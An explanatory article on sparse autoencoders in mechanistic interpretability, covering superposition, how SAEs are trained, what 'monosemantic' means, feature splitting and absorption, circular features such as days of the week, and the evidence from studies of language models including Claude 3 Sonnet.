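# Monosemantic features from sparse autoencoders: the evidence in language and vision models, and whether it extends to numerical sequences and other data

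## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few units from a large set. In language and vision models, many of these units seem to respond to one recognisable thing each, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A unit that does this is called monosemantic. SAEs became common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, after 2023, when the method produced readable units in a small language model. Researchers still disagree about how far the units reflect the network rather than the method or the training data, and about whether the results hold for networks trained on other data, especially time series (measurements ordered in time), where the first studies appeared only in 2025 and 2026.

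### Activations and neurons

A network processes its input in layers and, in most current designs, position by position. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and many vision models split an image into small squares. At each position a layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that position. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

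Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that all read from and add to one shared vector per token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Attention layers then move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Even in large models, neurons must share these dimensions, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

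A neuron is one entry of an activation in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applying the function entry by entry makes the individual entries of an MLP layer special. Those of the residual stream should not be, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same output. In practice they are somewhat special, which *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.

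Some neurons come close to representing a single thing. Vision models contain neurons that detect curves at one orientation, and language models contain neurons that detect French text. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. In a language model with a single layer, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. An Alignment Forum essay, *Superposition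 is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an earlier count for one small language model that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

Such neurons make a network hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Features as directions, and superposition

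The way out is to stop looking at neurons and look for features, the properties of the input that the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength on this input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that activations decompose into features that can be understood independently and that each feature has a direction. Only the representation of a feature has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, may be a very complicated function of the text, but the network can still represent the result as a direction.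 The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Another reason to expect linearity is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, but not if its representation is more complicated.

The hypothesis has known gaps. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Each circle takes up two dimensions and may be a single two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features. The survey does not settle which.

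Directions alone do not explain polysemantic neurons, since a network could give each feature its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, there are more useful features than dimensions, so the network stores them along directions that overlap. In high-dimensional spaces, these overlaps can be small. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlaps still cause interference, because when one feature is present, a readout along any overlapping direction picks up some of it too.

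To find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They generated the data, so they knew the true features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and training penalized errors on some features more than on others. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when all features were always active, but it began to store more than five as the features became rarer. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and in the sparsest data every feature shared dimensions with others.

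Shi and colleagues calculate exactly when superposition helps in the smallest case, two on/off features in one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network can store the first and ignore the second, with an expected squared error of p. Or it can store their difference and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel, so the total expected error is 2p². Storing the difference therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. The readout must be nonlinear, because the best linear one recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. So superposition helps when there are many more features than dimensions, each feature is rarely active, and a nonlinearity can filter out the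 interference.

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, but there are others. If two features are each represented by one of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a single on/off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron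 with two meanings. Whether a particular network uses superposition therefore has to be measured, and the question comes up again with small forecasting models.

### Three features in two dimensions

An example small enough to check by hand shows what an SAE has to undo. Three features, A, B and C, share a space of two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which Elhage and colleagues regard as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features. In coordinates:

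A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two coordinates play the part of neurons, with no ReLU of their own. Now add three latents, the name for the hidden units of an SAE. Each one multiplies the activation by the direction of one feature, coordinate by coordinate, sums the result and applies a ReLU. With every active feature at strength 1, the readings are these:

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
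|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, but each latent is active only when its own feature is present. With one active feature, the recovery is exact at any strength. For example, if A has strength 1, the raw products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the two negative ones. With two features active at strength 1, the right latents respond, but each has the value 0.5 instead of 1 because the other feature contributes −0.5. With all three active at strength 1, the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish this input from an empty one.

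How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, 57 per cent do, and the latents are wrong more often than right. Having more dimensions also helps, because the directions can overlap less. For three directions in two dimensions, the worst overlap cannot be smaller than 0.5. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the same formula, which Shi and colleagues give, sets a lower bound of about 0.04.

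The two-feature rows also contain more information than the ReLU latents extract. The activation for A and B lies between their directions and can be built from them only with strength 1 of each. A search for the fewest features that explain each activation would find the right answer.

### The sparse autoencoder

The example assumed that the directions were known. In a trained network nobody knows them, and the task is to find them from a large collection of activations. The idea of doing so by demanding sparsity comes from the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of elements from which they could build any small patch of a natural photograph using only a few at a time. The elements that came out looked like short edges at various positions and orientations, much like the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. This technique, sparse coding,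 runs a search for every input. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It turns an activation x of n numbers into N latent values z, where N is usually much larger than n. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. E, D and the offsets b and c are what training adjusts, so as to minimise

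‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

over millions or billions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of latent value and so pushes most latents to zero, with λ setting the price. One would rather charge for the number of active latents, but that number jumps when a latent switches on and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The columns of D must also keep length 1. Otherwise, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, note, training could escape the penalty by shrinking the latent values and stretching the directions.

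Bricken and colleagues preferred this encoder to a more compute-intensive search for two reasons. The encoder scales to billions of activations, and a search might recover features that the network itself cannot access using only matrix multiplications and simple nonlinearities. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its proponents have not tested it.

The loss rewards a short and accurate description of the activations, but has no term for whether the latents match the network's features. An SAE for the triangle could have a fourth latent that points at 60 degrees, halfway between A and B. When A and B are both present at strength 1, this latent alone can rebuild the activation with a penalty of λ, while separate latents for A and B would incur a penalty of 2λ. If the pair is common in the data, the loss favours a latent for the combination, whether or not the network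 treats A and B as separate.

The L1 penalty also makes every latent value too low by the same amount, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. For a single feature of strength t, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2.

The expansion factor of an SAE is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activations, N/n. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, giving expansion factors of 1 to 256. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 latents, a factor of 8. L0 is the average number of latents active at one input position. A lower L0 means a sparser description and, for a dictionary of a given size, usually a worse reconstruction, so a reconstruction error is hard to interpret without the L0.

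A dead latent never, or almost never, activates. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Without intervention, up to 90 per cent of latents in wide dictionaries can die. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Together with better encoder initialization, this kept the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

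The researcher chooses N, and many latents may overlap, so those 16 million latents are not a count of GPT-4's features. Gemma Scope, which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which latents are active:

- Gated SAEs separate the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its value, and penalise only the former, which removes most of the shrinkage.
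- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest latent values at each position, so that the researcher sets L0 directly.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a whole batch of positions, k per position on average, which lets some positions use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents, with an approximate gradient to get round the jump.
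- Matryoshka SAEs train a nested series of dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the activation without the latents added after it, so that narrow latents are less able to take over from general ones.

On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK activated a single latent at some positions and more than 80 at others. Most of these designs reconstruct activations better than the original SAE at the same L0, but that does not make their latents easier to understand. In a blind comparison, human raters found the latents of gated SAEs and original SAEs about equally interpretable.

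## What counts as a monosemantic feature

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of thing. Papers on SAEs use the term for at least five different properties, and a latent can have some without the others. In the table, C stands for a concept, such as Arabic script, and a latent is active when its value is above a threshold, usually zero.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Specificity | When the latent is active, C is present |
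| Sensitivity | When C is present, the latent is active |
| Nameability | People can say what C is |
| Disentanglement | The latent varies independently of the other latents |
| Effect | Changing the latent's value changes the model's output in a way that fits C |

### Five claims behind one word

Specificity is closest to the literal meaning. It is the probability P(C | active), the share of the latent's active positions at which C is present. Sensitivity is P(active | C), the share of positions with C at which the latent is active. Machine learning papers usually call the two precision and recall. (In medicine, specificity means the share of healthy people who test negative. That measure would be useless here, because any latent that is active on one token in a thousand is inactive on almost all tokens without C.)

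One latent that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer language model is specific to Arabic script but not fully sensitive to it. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent for Arabic script was active. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent typically responds only to the second. Filtering Arabic out of a dataset with this latent would therefore leave some Arabic behind, though it would remove little other text.

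Whether people can name C depends partly on the people. The same dictionary has three latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols. One had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. They then worked out that it is active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The latent was just as specific before anyone could name its concept.

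The requirement that latents vary independently comes from older work on representation learning, which assumes that a few independent factors, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting, produce the data. A representation is called disentangled if each factor has its own unit, so that changing one factor changes only that unit. SAE latents can fail this test and pass the others. For example, the other two base64 latents, one responding mainly to letters and the other mainly to digits, are easy to name but far from independent, since a token made of digits contains no letters. The older methods also usually learn fewer factors than the data have dimensions, while an SAE learns more. Papers on SAEs therefore tend to use "disentangled" more loosely. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) count latents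 as more disentangled if their decoder directions are less alike, and if removing the latents for one class of text leaves classifiers for other classes intact.

Showing that a latent affects the model's output takes separate evidence, because SAE training uses only the activations. A latent could correspond to a pattern in the data that the later layers don't use. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic latent by ablating it (setting it to zero), which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also steered it to its highest observed value after a prompt listing the numbers 1 to 10, and the model produced Arabic script.

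Measuring a latent's effects can also mislead. The same researchers compared latents from two models that differed only in their random starting weights. One latent from each model responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The two latents' values have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the possible next tokens are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. The negative correlation comes from thousands of other tokens, which the model would almost never have produced at that point.

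### How researchers test the claims

The easiest test is to read the inputs on which the latent has its highest values, and many papers present latents this way. These examples are misleading in two ways. They leave out inputs on which the latent is weakly active, which may not fit the same description. For the Arabic latent, 98 per cent of tokens with a value above 5 are in Arabic script, but only 25 per cent of tokens on which it is barely active are. They also leave out inputs where C is present and the latent is inactive, so they cannot show a lack of sensitivity.

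Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each latent's or neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them to include weak activations. One of the researchers then rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. He considered his confidence in an explanation, how well the inputs and the promoted output tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. Intervals with higher activations fitted the explanations better. The weak activations may mean that a latent's direction differs slightly from the feature's. They matter less than their number suggests because the model has only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. This isn't guaranteed in deeper models.

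Human rating is slow, so most studies now use automated interpretation, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model reads examples of text together with the latent's values and writes a description. A model then receives the description, without the values, and predicts how active the latent will be on new text. The score is the agreement between the predicted and true values. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude for both steps, with 540 predictions per latent (60 snippets of nine tokens each). Bills and colleagues had scored neurons on a mix of top examples and random text. For a latent that is inactive on most text, this mainly tests whether the description separates very high values from zero, so Bricken and colleagues drew half of their snippets from across the range of the latent's values. In a second test, Claude used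 the description to predict which output tokens the latent promotes, with a chance accuracy of 50%.

The first kind of score combines nameability, specificity and sensitivity in one number and leaves out the latent's effect on the output. A low score can mean that the latent has no describable concept, or that the describing model overlooked it, as people at first overlooked the rule for the base64 latent. A latent can score high despite missing some cases. If it responds to 95 per cent of the words that start with S, the description "words that start with S" will still predict its values well. Vision researchers can also use a MonoSemanticity score, which measures the similarity between the images that activate a latent. Researchers have needed other measures for time series.

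Labelled data allow separate tests of specificity and sensitivity if the labels are right. Bricken and colleagues wrote simple rules for a few concepts. For Arabic script, which has its own range of character codes, the correlation between the rule and the latent was 0.74. For base64 it was only 0.38, mostly because the rule also matched hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. Their rule for DNA sequences missed strings with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", on which the DNA latent was correctly active.

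Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a property with no such ambiguity, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the first letter from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B, then searched the public Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent that best matched each probe. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The choice of sparsity therefore influences which of the two claims an SAE's latents meet.

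### Feature splitting

The three base64 latents come from a dictionary with 4,096 latents. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary with 512 latents on the same layer, which had a single latent that seemed to be active on all base64 text, and one with 16,384, which had many more than three base64 latents. They called this "feature splitting". Other concepts split in the same way, and one of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

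Splitting is often more than an artefact, because the model treats the separated cases differently. The latent for digits in base64 promotes mostly the same next tokens as the one for letters, but gives much less weight to digits. The tokenizer would have merged two successive digits into one token, so a single digit is rarely followed by another. In the smallest of the three dictionaries, a latent for "the" in mathematical text promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest, a latent for "the" in texts on machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Latents from a smaller dictionary can also merge in a larger one, so the refinement does not form a neat tree.

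Chanin and colleagues measured splitting with sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a fixed number of latents. If a probe with two latents does clearly better than a probe with one, the concept has probably split. In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the best probe for words that start with L uses one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs but did not consider it a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and name.

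The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that it will list a model's features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach such a set. They swapped groups of similar latents between SAEs of different sizes to see what the larger ones add. Bussmann and colleagues report that when the dictionary doubles, only about a third of the larger one's latents represent anything new. The others describe more sparsely what the smaller dictionary already covered.

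Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs", which decompose the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Many latents turned out to be combinations of parts that resemble the latents of smaller SAEs. In an earlier version of this work, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A small dictionary therefore leaves out some features, and the latents of a large one are not the smallest units. This counts against the conjecture, at least for the dictionary sizes researchers have tried.

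### Feature absorption

In feature splitting, each new latent still has a clear rule. Sometimes a general latent remains in a larger dictionary but no longer activates on some inputs that fit its rule, because a more specific latent covers them. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect detector. But it is inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell this word. A latent for "short" in its various spellings is active instead.

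Chanin and colleagues then asked which latent gives the model the first letter of "short". The "short" latent's direction has a component along the probe's direction for S, about a fifth as large as that of the "starts with S" latent. But the "short" latent is about five times as active on this word as the "starts with S" latent is on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than ablating any other latent. The ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the component along the probe's direction, which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

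A small experiment shows that the training objective produces this. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four features at right angles, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features, B, occur only with the common one, A, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for A was then active only when A was present without B, and the latent for B had the direction of A and B combined. The A latent was still perfectly specific, but its sensitivity was 80 per cent, because B was present in a fifth of the inputs with A.

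The L1 penalty favours this solution for the same reason that it favoured a combined latent in the triangle. The penalty falls by less when the two directions are at right angles, because the sum of two unit vectors then has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ for one combined latent instead of 2λ for two separate ones. Combining latents lowers the penalty in this way whenever one feature implies another, which is common in language.

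Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, reports that absorption is often partial, with the general latent weakly active and other latents making up the difference.

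The most successful reply so far is the Matryoshka SAE, in which an early "starts with S" latent cannot leave "short" to a more specific latent that comes later. Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested groups on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size:

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
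| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. The two kinds of SAE got similar scores from automated interpretation, although one had ten times as much absorption as the other. Rating descriptions of individual latents is evidently a poor way to detect gaps in what those latents cover.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested objective keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another L0. The evidence on absorption also comes mostly from the first letters of words, which have exact labels but are an unusual concept.

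### Days of the week and other curved concepts

A latent with a single direction may be the wrong kind of unit for concepts with an internal order, such as dates, temperatures and colours. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that need more than one dimension. It calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never present together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be mutually exclusive ones. A feature that cannot be split this way is irreducible.

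An SAE that represented a circle with two latents would need both to be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it will probably learn many latents with similar directions instead. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the latents of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Irreducibility is a matter of degree in practice, and these clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all the clusters on the researchers' measure of it. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. Few other clusters were interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

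To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the point on the circle to another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation.

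Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) narrow this result in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that, when asked for the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into an unrelated addition problem, the model most often gave the sum, 14, or, oddly, 114. At the position where the answer forms, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18. The model uses the circle to identify the month mentioned in the question, but another mechanism does the arithmetic.

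Researchers also disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between early and late hours, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

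Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation step by step around the circle in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Earlier experiments had found smooth transitions, but Gupta and colleagues say these appear only when the intervention is close to the output. Their conclusion is compatible with Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature, which does not require continuity. It may not extend to colours or temperatures, because there are only seven days to represent.

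Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs handle such shapes in general. A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which each position corresponds to a value of the concept. In the best case, a small fixed group of latents is active for every value and together spans the space that contains the manifold. At the other extreme, each latent covers its own part of the manifold. They trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs spread each manifold over many more latents than its dimensions require, and these latents are partly redundant. When the concept is the calendar year, for example, some latents are active every tenth year and encode the last digit, while others carry information about the decade.

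A latent of this kind can be specific and easy to name, but its name doesn't show that it is one piece of a representation of years. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering single latents often works badly, since changing one piece alone pushes the activation off the manifold. They also tried to group the latents that belong to the same manifold. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but using statistics on which latents are active together succeeded. They still regard this as an unreliable workaround, because many latents belong to more than one manifold.

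Other papers change the unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with subspaces of several dimensions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) note that an ordinary latent records whether a concept is present and how strongly, but not where. They give each latent a map of values over the image. When a handwritten digit moved across an image, a standard SAE kept switching to different latents, while in their design the same latents stayed active and the values on their maps moved with the digit.

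### One concept at what level of detail?

The neuron whose activity best matches the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues treat this as superposition, since languages rarely occur together and can share a neuron with little interference. One could also call it a monosemantic neuron for non-English text. Its specificity is very low if C is Arabic script but may be high if C is non-English text. The base64 latent in the smallest dictionary likewise detects one thing or three, depending on whether base64 counts as a single concept. Specificity and sensitivity can be calculated exactly once C is chosen, but they do not determine which C to choose.

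One way to choose the level of detail is to follow the distinctions the model makes. By this standard, letters and digits in base64 should be separate features, because the model predicts different tokens after them. But a model can use several levels at once. Gemma-2-2B needs the meaning of the word "short" and, when asked for it, the word's first letter, so neither "short" nor "starts with S" is the only correct level. Matryoshka SAEs keep general and specific latents side by side, but the researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested groups. Using the model as the standard also requires evidence of a feature's effects because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well.

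So "one concept" is well defined only at a chosen level of detail. The distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic units is still not arbitrary, because some units are polysemantic at any level of detail for which people have words. The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars is an example, since no everyday concept covers all three but leaves out most other things. Many units fall between that neuron and the DNA latent, and whether they count as monosemantic depends on the concept, the activity threshold and the data that the researcher uses.

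## The evidence in language models

Language models provide the strongest evidence for monosemantic latents, because researchers can read the inputs, define some properties of text exactly and measure how the output changes. Some experiments study a few well-chosen latents in detail, and others score latents drawn at random. The evidence is less encouraging on how much of a model's activity the latents cover together.

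### Latents chosen for close study

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 100 billion tokens of text. The sparse autoencoder for its 512 neurons had 4,096 latents, and they picked four whose concepts a short rule can detect: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64.

The Arabic latent is highly specific when it is strongly active, but it misses some Arabic text. The correlation between a latent and its rule, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity, is 0.74 for Arabic, 0.8 for DNA and 0.55 for Hebrew.

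To estimate how much the Arabic latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, the researchers multiplied its decoder direction by the weights that lead from the MLP layer to the output. Most of the estimates were close to zero, but a small, separate group, made up of Arabic characters and fragments of them, was far above it. The ablations were consistent with this. They made Arabic tokens less likely, and the only tokens they made more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

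To check whether the SAE had just rediscovered an Arabic neuron, the researchers searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among them, in a single example. The latent's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons. For this latent, the evidence for specificity and effect is strong, and the evidence for sensitivity is moderate. We can infer little about typical latents from this, because the researchers chose these four for being easy to analyse.

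In a model with one layer, latents act on the output almost directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports similar latents in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models with several layers. One latent is active mostly on apostrophes and weakly on some other punctuation. It is not active on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", which other latents respond to. Ablating it lowers the score of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, which makes sense because "s" follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". This latent is also specific and has a sensible effect, but it is not sensitive to apostrophes in general.

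The same researchers tested whether a few latents carry the information that the model needs for a task. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on the same text with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded the latent values and copied them into the original run, starting with the latents that mattered most. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed to copy fewer latents than principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to bring the output equally close to the Vanessa version. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This supports the claim about effects, but only for a group of latents on one task. The sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less well, and copying all of their latents still left the output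 further from the Vanessa version.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from test models to a commercial one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Their best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested the specificity of this latent and three others, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each, a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the latent matched its description. The text matched well wherever the latents were strongly active. Weak activity was less specific, and the bridge latent responded weakly to other bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

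Sensitivity was harder to test, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate every kind of text about a bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. The latent probably responds to something closer to the bridge itself, since a detector for the English words "Golden Gate" would not activate in all these cases.

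When the researchers set this latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the latent can influence the output in a way that fits its name, but not what it does at its normal values.

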